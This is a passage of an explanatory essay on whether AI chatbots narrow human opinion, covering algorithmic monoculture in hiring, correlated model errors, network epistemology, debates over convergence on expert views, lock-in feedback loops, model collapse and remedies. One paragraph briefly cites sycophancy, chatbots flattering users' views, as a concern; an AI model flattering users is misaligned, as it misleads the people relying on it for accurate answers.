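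In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. Both methods make random mistakes, but the algorithm makes fewer. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Two human evaluators produce separate rankings, but firms that both use the algorithm get the same one.

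For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The figures below assume a Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the person the firm hires.

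| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 6.18, although they would have had 6.21 if both had kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in road traffic, where a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

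The reason is that if both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the second name on the list, since the first has already been hired. If it uses its own ranking instead, it often gets its own first choice, who is better on average than the second choice on a shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Rather than hire the top two candidates from a single meeting, the committee might do better to hire one, meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

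They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithm with this effect exists however good the human evaluators are. They didn't prove that every shared algorithm is harmful, and in the example, one that put the best candidate first 64% of the time would leave both firms better off. The loss is also small, at less than half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

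### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model helps an employer or a reader escape monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

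On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or of the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

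Chance is an easy baseline to exceed here, because some wrong answers are nearly right, and a good student who misses the correct answer is more likely to choose one of those than a wild one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may make the same mistakes for this reason. People presumably make them too, and the study has no human comparison, so we can't tell from it whether a panel of models is less independent than a panel of experts. It does show that, as with Parikh's one-word prompts, a second model provides much less than a second independent opinion.

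The models in that study are now old, but the problem seems to persist. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge, both marking work against set criteria. Their errors were correlated, even with each company's more expensive version. The study lists several possible causes, including shared habits from training and overly literal reading. The human markers may also have disagreed among themselves, in which case some of the "errors" may not have been errors.

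Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions, with 20 language models as recruiters. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that using a variety of models gave little protection to applicants whom the models generally rated poorly. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got no interviews.

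The results changed when the simulation limited each firm to one vacancy and each person to one job. Under full monoculture, where all firms used the same model, the same few applicants got most of the offers and took the ones they liked best, so the other firms moved down their lists. Applicants who found work therefore got jobs they preferred more than those they got with varied models. Monoculture also made luck and persistence matter less. Someone who applied to 30 firms instead of one was about seven times as likely to find work when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

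Of the language-model arrangements, firms did worst using one randomly chosen model and best when each used a leading company's latest model. The latest models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their accuracy more than made up for this.

### Disagreement in research

Researchers learn from each other's mistakes, which hiring firms don't usually do. But Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, used computer models in 2007 and 2010 to show that a research community doesn't always do best when everyone hears every result at once.

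In these models, each scientist tries whichever of two methods, such as two treatments, currently seems better. They update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone in a well-connected community may abandon it at once, and nobody will then produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a less connected community, some people don't hear about the poor results, so they keep testing the method.

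Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time, and the old one is known to work 50% of the time. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment has about a 17% chance of working for fewer than five. If ten teams all rely on one such trial, there is a 17% chance that they all give up on the better treatment. If each team runs its own trial and hears nothing from the others, one or two will probably give up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in ten million. The drawback is that the teams with unlucky results go on using the worse treatment for longer.

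Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria, and most researchers lost interest. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

*The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), which applies such research to a large astronomy project, summarises the modelling results as a trade-off in which less connected communities are more likely to reach the truth but take longer. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that this effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are almost equally good. In the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), the community reached a wrong consensus only in isolated cases,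 all on harder problems in networks where everyone was connected to everyone else. Networks that had split into separate pieces failed differently, because some groups never heard the evidence that would have changed their minds.

Some evidence comes from real laboratories. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* summarises a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised research communities were much less likely to hold up in later experiments, because the original experiments weren't independent of each other.

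If researchers everywhere asked a chatbot which approaches looked promising, it could turn a loosely connected community into a tightly connected one. But the harm in Zollman's models comes from people giving up on a method, and opinions matter only because they determine what people test. Scientists who thought a hypothesis was probably wrong but still had funding to test it would do just as well as scientists who believed it. Conversely, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), scientists who want to fit in may hold accurate beliefs but act against them, so their colleagues never see the evidence that acting on those beliefs would have produced.

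### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument for diversity makes the stronger claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a simulation and a theorem to support it. In the simulation, problem-solvers search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem-solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible problem-solvers, and it stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random, with each member taking over where the last got stuck. The random team did better.

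*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains why a random team can outperform a team of the best problem-solvers. The best problem-solvers tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. Members of a random team are individually worse but get stuck in different places, so when one is stuck, another can often make progress.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejected both parts of the argument. Her main objection to the theorem is that its conclusion adds little to its assumptions. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no problem-solver always succeeds alone, that whenever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of one problem-solver do no better than a single copy. It follows easily that the full set of problem-solvers beats any number of copies of the best one.

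The formal version of the theorem involves picking people at random from a pool, with enough repeat picks that the "diverse" team almost certainly includes everyone, while the "best" team consists of copies of one person. In Thompson's illustration, the pool contains six problem-solvers. A team of fifty random picks from this pool beats the best fifty of 10,000 random picks, because those best fifty are all copies of the same problem-solver. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem is no guide to hiring.

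Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. If diversity explained the random team's success, the most diverse teams possible should have done even better. She tried several, and all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also pointed out that Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which counts how many numbers differ between two problem-solvers, could just as well measure hostility, in which case the simulation would show that hostility trumps ability.

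These objections seem right, and nobody should cite the theorem as proof that diverse groups of people make better decisions. But the assumption Thompson finds most artificial is more realistic for AI. She notes that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Fifty employees who put the same problem to the same chatbot come fairly close to being fifty copies, though their questions and its answers will vary a little. The theorem still supports a modest lesson, which is that another copy of the best adviser won't help when the existing copies are stuck.

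How much harm a narrower range of opinion does depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. For example, a group needs only one member who can find a proof, as long as someone can check it.

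### Mill's argument about understanding

All these arguments concern a group's chance of getting the right answer. John Stuart Mill made a different one in *On Liberty* (1859), which applies even if the shared opinion is entirely true. Mill thought that people who never hear a belief challenged come to hold it as a "dead dogma". They can't say why it is true, and eventually they no longer fully understand it or act on it. He gave the example of Christians who sincerely professed that the poor are blessed but didn't let that belief affect how they lived.

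Mill insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest, because teachers who don't believe them present them too weakly. He wouldn't have been satisfied with a chatbot that adds a paragraph of objections to its answer.

Yet he accepted that as humanity improved, people would stop disputing more and more doctrines, and he called this narrowing "inevitable and indispensable". He complained that it removed a useful kind of exercise, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute that would confront learners with the difficulties of a question as vividly as a committed opponent would. A chatbot that argued hard for the other side on request might be such a substitute, though it is doubtful that many people would ask for one.

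The harm Mill describes is real, but it affects some people more than others. Someone who washes their hands gets the full benefit of the germ theory of disease without being able to defend it. People need to know the reasons for a belief when they have to apply it in new circumstances, such as when a doctor faces an unfamiliar infection or a voter decides whether free speech covers a new case.

### The case for converging on expert opinion

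Several writers welcome the effect on public opinion that critics of chatbots fear. The philosopher Dan Williams made the fullest case in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay that Language Log dates to 3 March 2026. He argues that public opinion was in poor condition before chatbots. Social media had shifted influence away from experts and traditional editors, given a hearing to views the establishment had ignored, including conspiracy theories and quack medicine, and rewarded people for putting on a show. Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

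Williams gives two main reasons to expect this. AI companies make money by selling expertise, so partisan or false answers lose them customers and expose them to lawsuits. Chatbots are also better than experts at explaining things. They can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines at any length without getting tired or talking down to them.

Eric Levitz's Vox article *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) develops both points. A law firm won't pay for a model that invents entertaining summaries of cases, whereas a social media company can earn as much from a flat-Earth video as from a lecture on astrophysics. Conversations with chatbots are also usually private, so people can admit they were wrong without public embarrassment. Levitz cites a 2024 study in which people who believed conspiracy theories made lasting changes to their views after debating them with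 a chatbot.

The best evidence about accuracy in everyday use comes from Thomas Renault and co-authors, who analysed 1.67 million requests from X users for the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a claim. The economics blogger Noah Smith reports the main figures in Asia Times. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers matched each other 64% of the time, so the chatbots were only a little less reliable by this measure. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

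The two chatbots agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. This is less agreement than people who hope for convergence, or fear it, would expect. Fact-checking requests often concern breaking news or ambiguous claims, for which there is little evidence. The chatbots probably agree more on settled questions.

Smith also argues that a chatbot's opinions should lie closer to the national average than those of a person's friends. A Democrat who talks politics with friends is mostly talking to other Democrats, but a chatbot learned from text by people of all parties. He thinks chatbots therefore give a voice to a silent majority of moderates. The *Financial Times* reached a similar conclusion in its analysis, which used simulated users.

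In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews cites American television news as a precedent. He distinguishes media that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to the news on ABC, CBS or NBC. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Americans had a broadly shared picture of events.

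That picture was also narrow and sometimes wrong. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews calls the result of this system "an inherently limited and slanted consensus", and Levitz argues that it helped the government wage the Vietnam War on the basis of lies. Three networks that quote the same officials are, in effect, hardly more than one source. But the consensus could change. The country and its broadcasters changed their minds, and a few years after the firing Smith could say the same things on air without trouble.

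The optimists acknowledge the risks. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Williams calls his own thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his personal use of chatbots. He also concedes that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society", meaning the variety of beliefs and ways of forming them. He thinks critics will deal with these problems better once they recognise that chatbots correct the faults of social media instead of repeating them.

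### What the critics reply

The blog From Arse to Elbow disputes the history, arguing that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to rise in the 1970s for political reasons unrelated to social media, so a technology that undid social media's effects wouldn't necessarily reunite the country. The blogger adds that some of today's fringe opinions will turn out to be right, and that a technology that spreads conventional wisdom will make it harder for them to gain acceptance. Levitz worries about a milder version of this, in which experts' honest mistakes become harder to detect and correct.

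The expertise may also be out of date. In *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, Banjo (2026) asked a friend for the best business books he had read recently and received a list from Claude that began with *The World Is Flat*, Friedman's 2005 book in praise of globalisation. She thinks the models have absorbed a fading centre-left consensus because so much of their training text expresses it. This is only an anecdote, but the error is plausible, and all models would share it because they learned from text written in the same period.

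Roper objects that the companies owning the models have less interest than an ordinary newspaper in challenging the powerful. In UnHerd, James Rosen-Birch points to sycophancy, which would weaken the hopes for convergence as much as the fears of it.

The argument from commercial incentives is weaker than it looks on the questions that divide people, because customers push companies towards accuracy mainly where they can check the answers. A law firm soon discovers that a case cited by a model doesn't exist, and stops paying for the model, but a slightly one-sided account of a general strike won't make the firm lose a lawsuit. Political opinion is largely about things that customers can't check. Levitz replies that it is hard to build political bias into a model without making it less useful for work. That may discourage an owner from adding a slant, but it doesn't remove one that the model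 picked up in training.

A final objection is that public knowledge depends on argument between people as well as on good sources. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* suggests that a web of human go-betweens who dispute each other's claims may regulate information better than AI guided by expert consensus, and that AI could damage that web. Levitz gives the example of chatbots taking readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, so that the supply of accurate reporting for them to converge on may shrink.

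Williams is probably right about questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, where the experts have strong evidence and many members of the public are wrong in the same direction. But chatbots look good partly because he compares them with social media. In the British trials, they improved people's knowledge of political facts no more than search engines did. Someone who gives up conspiracy videos for a chatbot gains a lot, but a person who used to read several newspapers may gain nothing and lose some variety.

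### Conditions for help and harm

Whether convergence on one source makes a group's average answer better depends on comparing the source with the group, not with its members. If the average guess is off by *b* and the source is off by *e*, the average after everyone takes the advice is off by

(1 − w)b + we

Suppose the source is 10 too high and uptake is one third. If the public's average estimate is 20 too high, the source reduces that error to 16.7. If people's errors cancel out, as they roughly did when Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight, the average goes from exactly right to 3.3 too high. Experts and chatbots therefore help a crowd most when a popular misconception pushes everyone the same way, and can do harm when individual errors would otherwise cancel out.

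The source also helps more when its errors are independent of the public's. If the public is 20 too high and the source is 10 too low, the public ends up only 10 too high. If the source learned from what the public wrote and is 18 too high, the public barely improves, to 19.3 too high. A model that has learned popular misconceptions is least useful on the questions where people most need correcting, and comparing it with rival models that share its errors won't reveal the problem.

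The kind of question determines what a group can lose at all:

| Kind of question | Example | Effect of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| People only need to agree | Which side of the road to drive on | Helps, whatever the answer |
| Each person acts on their own answer | Whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol | Helps if the source is better than the person |
| A group combines its members' answers | How much a new railway will cost | Helps only if the source corrects an error the group already shares |
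| A community is still searching | Which of two treatments deserves more research | Harms if everyone stops looking in the same direction |
| There may be no correct answer | How far to trade liberty for safety | The error formulas don't apply |

The last row covers much of politics. There is no true value to measure against, so nobody can say that a spread of opinions contains errors that cancel. The harm is instead to democracy, which is supposed to find out what citizens want and strike a balance between them. If they want the same thing because they all asked the same adviser, the vote mainly reflects the adviser's views. People might reasonably object to this even if they couldn't point to anyone it had made worse off.

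Finally, the harm from a shared mistake depends on how soon someone corrects it. Centralisation can speed up correction, because a company that finds an error in its model can fix it for hundreds of millions of users at once, whereas an error in a textbook may survive for decades in old copies. But someone has to find the error first, so they need another source of information or enough stubbornness to distrust the answer, as well as a way to be heard. In Zollman's models, a few such people can be enough, provided they keep producing evidence and others eventually look at it. A society could therefore lose much of its variety of opinion without much harm to its knowledge, as long as it kept some people whose job is to check and the loss wasn't permanent.

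## Whether the narrowing could become permanent

Chatbots could make a narrowing of opinion last longer than newspapers or television did, because their influence on users feeds back into their training. Some people who ask a model questions move a little towards its answers. They then write posts, articles and messages that reflect what they now think, and developers train the next model on that text.

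This means the answer *a* in the uptake model is no longer fixed. If *a* always equals the current average of users' opinions, that average never changes, but the spread shrinks as fast as it would around a fixed answer. Once everyone agrees, the AI model learns and repeats the shared opinion, and nothing inside the loop would show whether that opinion is true.

Developers can't break the loop just by removing AI-written text from the training data. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films ever made and then writes the article unaided. No detector would flag the article, because a human wrote it, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

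### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

In the formal model, *n* people and one language model estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each of them makes a new measurement, which is right on average but has a random error. Each person combines their own measurements with the language model's latest estimate, and the language model combines its own measurements with everyone's latest estimates. Every estimate comes with a precision, which measures how much evidence seems to be behind it. The language model multiplies each person's reported precision by a trust factor λ₁, and each person multiplies the language model's by a trust factor λ₂.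 A factor of 1 means taking the reported precision at face value, and 0.1 means treating the estimate as a tenth as precise as reported.

The trouble comes from double-counting. A person treats the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes what that person reported earlier. The person's next report therefore counts some measurements twice, and the language model learns from that report in turn. The group ends up with a false belief if

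n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If the product is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth.

Suppose there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.2, so the product of the three numbers is 4. Each time a piece of evidence passes from the users to the language model and back, its apparent weight quadruples. After ten such trips, it counts about a million times over. By then each person has made only about twenty measurements of their own, and the new ones they keep adding have almost no effect.

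The condition looks easy to meet, since with 100 users any trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough. The threshold is this low because the language model adds up its users' reports as if each were independent evidence. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/n and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, which says that people tend to give each member's view less weight as a group grows.

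"False" here also means only "not exactly right". The final belief is an average of everyone's measurements, with the early ones counting most, and it can be quite accurate. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the group's typical error would be only about 3% of the error in one person's single measurement. The theorem shows that the group becomes far too certain and stops learning. This would do most harm if the truth later changed, or if the early evidence misled everyone in the same way.

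To test the idea on opinions, the team had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an adviser they all consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether population decline will be good for younger generations. In each round, the adviser read everyone's statements and announced a combined view. The simulated people then revised their statements, with instructions on how far to trust the adviser.

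After 200 rounds, the group had converged on all four topics, each time near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Simple averaging can't produce that shift, so the drift to the extreme presumably comes from how GPT-4.1-Nano summarises and revises opinions. The convergence is less surprising, because the simulated people were told to trust the adviser and received no new evidence.

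### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over a year. They removed conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts that users mentioned, and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. A larger size means more diverse conversations. They concentrated on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

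Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from the three dates with enough data on which the website switched to a newer version of one of its models. Each time, the trend in diversity turned downwards. Other influences on what people talk about usually change smoothly, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version caused it. But alternative measures gave mixed results for one of the dates.

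The team then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the bends didn't just reflect different people arriving. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for lock-in. The test measures what people typed about, not what they believed, and people may raise fewer moral topics simply because a new version is better at writing code. The test also covers only three dates. Most importantly, the loop requires each new version to learn from text that earlier versions influenced, and the test doesn't show that this happened. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and admit that they don't know why diversity dropped, though their summary for general readers on the conference website mentions only the drops. They suggest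 that AI companies could run a much better test by randomising what users get, or that outsiders could run one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Models that learn from models

There is much more evidence on what happens if models learn only from other models and no longer from people. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

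Sampling alone can make the narrowing permanent. Suppose one in every thousand texts a model generates expresses a minority view, and the next model is trained on a thousand of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the view, in which case the next model never learns it and can't pass it on. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if every generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the previous one, variety eventually falls to zero.

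They also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on the previous one's output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 over successive models. When they mixed in 10% of the original data at each generation, performance got only slightly worse.

Developers rarely throw away old training data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing old data with model output and adding the output to it. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with each generation when the output replaced the old data, but not when it was added. For a simple kind of statistical model, the team proved that adding data keeps the error below a fixed limit.

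That is reassuring about quality but less so about rare opinions, which hardly affect a model's average error. In the same study, a model that generated faces from accumulated data still produced men and women, but eventually none wearing glasses. Filtering has a similar limitation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models on their own output for ten generations. Sentences kept a systematic link between form and meaning only when another model picked the clearest and most informative 70% of passages each time, not when the 70% was chosen at random. A filter like this preserves good grammar, but an unusual opinion survives only if the judging model rates the passage highly.

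Researchers disagree about how well human data protects against model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding new real data prevents collapse, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, since a model can stop improving without losing anything.

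How long total collapse would take matters more for permanence. *Position* (2025) calculates that in a simple version of the process, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It concludes that total collapse is virtually no threat at present because today's datasets are enormous. Rare views could still vanish long before total collapse.

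### Models in conversation

The range of what models say can also narrow without any retraining, when they read each other's output. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They ran three such conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped changing. The second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its opening, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. In a comparison on matched topics, Reddit users' discussions ranged more widely.

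The team tried thirteen remedies, including mixing models from different companies, enlarging the group and interrupting with random text every 30 rounds, but none reliably helped. Making one model's choice of words much more random increased its vocabulary 36-fold, but the distance its conversations travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. One training method made separate conversations differ more, but only because each ended up repeating its own nonsense.

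The comparison with Reddit is a little unfair, because people in a thread bring different experiences to it and copies of a model don't. Each model lost range, but they didn't all move in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3 moved towards collectivist language and GPT-4-mini towards individualist language. Kong and colleagues leave open what happens when people take part. Their result matters for the feedback loop mainly because text from conversations between models could already be narrow before anyone trains on it.

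### When people stop looking

Andrew Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans". This can happen even if the models don't get worse. Asking an AI takes less effort than searching a library, so people have less reason to seek out unusual knowledge. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), people then mostly encounter the most typical ideas and write about those, which makes the next model's training data even more typical. The neglected books would still exist, so this would be easier to reverse than the loss of the texts themselves, but someone would have to suspect that the books were worth reading.

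*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives an economic model of a related process. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and particular knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work things out for themselves produce both, but they personally benefit only from the particular knowledge. The general knowledge adds to a shared stock. If an AI supplies the particular knowledge, people make less effort and add less to the stock, which goes out of date as the world changes.

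Whether the stock of knowledge can shrink to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. Zero knowledge is a stable trap only if this elasticity exceeds 4. When the stock is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square, so halving the stock cuts that effort to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, the effort people actually make falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only to a half, and knowledge recovers.

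Above 4, a society that starts with enough knowledge can keep it, unless the AI becomes so accurate that the trap is the only possible outcome. Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of knowledge without destroying it.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. The closest evidence it cites comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, or spending the time they save on harder problems. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins) objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

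The model is also more about ignorance than uniformity. People who share a stock of knowledge hold the same beliefs about the general questions it covers, whatever its size, so a collapse leaves them knowing less but agreeing as much as before.

### What permanence requires

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop directly by adding an AI system to the DeGroot model of repeated averaging. The system learns a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. People reach a consensus with or without the system, so the paper examines how close that consensus comes to the average of their original information. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably bring it closer across different societies, but only if the system updates slowly enough, because a system that updates quickly mostly relearns beliefs it has already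 shaped.

All these results depend on conditions that would have to last as long as the narrowing does:

| Result | What becomes permanent | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in (Qiu and colleagues) | An overconfident shared belief | People treat the AI as an independent source, and trust stays above the threshold |
| AI in the DeGroot model (Acemoglu and colleagues) | A consensus that gives some people's information too much weight | Nobody learns anything from outside after the start |
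| Model collapse (Shumailov and colleagues) | The loss of rare content | Each model learns only from the previous one's output |
| Narrow conversations (Kong and colleagues) | A limited range of meaning | No people or outside information enter the conversation |
| Knowledge collapse (Acemoglu and colleagues) | No general knowledge | Effort is very elastic, and only people produce general knowledge |

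### What could break the loop

New experience is the most obvious source of variety. Suppose everyone moves a share *w* of the way towards the population's average opinion each year, and their separate experiences then push their opinions apart by adding a variance of *v*. The variance of opinion settles at

v / (1 − (1 − w)²)

If a year's experience typically shifts a person's opinion by 5 points, the standard deviation of opinion is about 16 when uptake is 5%, 6.7 when it is one third, and 5 when it is complete. Opinion narrows a lot but never becomes uniform. If people then stopped consulting the chatbot, the standard deviation would rise from 6.7 back to 16 in eight or nine years.

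Lock-in therefore requires people to give their own experience less and less weight, as they do in Qiu and colleagues' model. The experiments so far don't show this, and the basic-income study found no gradual build-up. But experience helps prevent lock-in only if it bears on the question. Few people ever observe anything that would test an opinion about central banking. They do notice the price of food, but they may ask a chatbot to explain it.

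Competing models could help by splitting the loop into smaller ones. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, lock-in occurs when the number of users multiplied by the trust in each direction exceeds 1. With trust at 0.2 in both directions, the result is 4 for one model with 100 users, but 0.4 for each of ten separate models with ten users. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalised chatbots would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but by their formula a chatbot with a single user causes lock-in only if at least one of the two trusts the other more than itself.

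*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also supports variety among models. In the DeGroot study, Acemoglu and colleagues found that local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improved learning in every society they considered. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic.

The models need separate sources as well as separate owners. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided that everything further up the chain rests on stable sources. One unstable source can contaminate every model downstream. Today's leading chatbots all learn from much the same web, which increasingly contains each other's output, and in Parikh's census they already gave very similar answers.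 Competition between them therefore probably protects against narrowing much less than one would expect from the number of companies.

Users might also start learning for themselves when copying fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and co-authors of Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning for yourself but leaves the population no better off, because more and more people copy outdated behaviour. Adding an AI that tracked the population's average didn't remove the paradox. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied something and failed then learned for themselves.

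This remedy depends on visible failures, which political opinions seldom produce. People could also adopt unusual opinions in reaction to sameness itself, but there seems to be no evidence yet that chatbot users do this.

Finally, AI systems can discover things that people didn't know. They do this most easily where a computer can check the result, as in games, the search for faster algorithms, and mathematical proof. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a steady supply of such discoveries, however small, to their knowledge model, the state of zero knowledge disappeared. More accurate personal advice still reduced the stock of knowledge, but not to zero.

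Discovery protects knowledge better than it protects variety of thought, because everyone can learn the same new theorem from the same chatbot. Discovery also does little for questions of value, where neither a computer check nor a failed replication can reveal a mistake. On those questions, a narrowing could last as long as people kept asking the same few systems and had no church, party, family or foreign country to give them a different answer.

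## What developers, users and governments can do

The argument for a singularity of thought fails if any of its premises fails, so a remedy needs to address only one. It can make chatbots' answers more varied, make people less ready to adopt those answers, or spread people over more systems. Most testing so far has been on the variety of answers, and it used metaphors rather than political topics.

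### Getting more varied answers

The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and five rewordings fixed in advance. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most language models would say and then choose something else. Each model answered each version 50 times.

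All five rewordings made the answers more spread out. With the poet instruction, the embeddings varied in roughly 120 independent directions for all the models together, up from 44, and in roughly 29 within a typical model, up from 17. The answers to the poet instruction were the shortest, so the gain didn't come from longer text.

Some of it may have come from fresher wording, though. The results were less impressive when a language model labelled the main idea in each answer:

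| | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |
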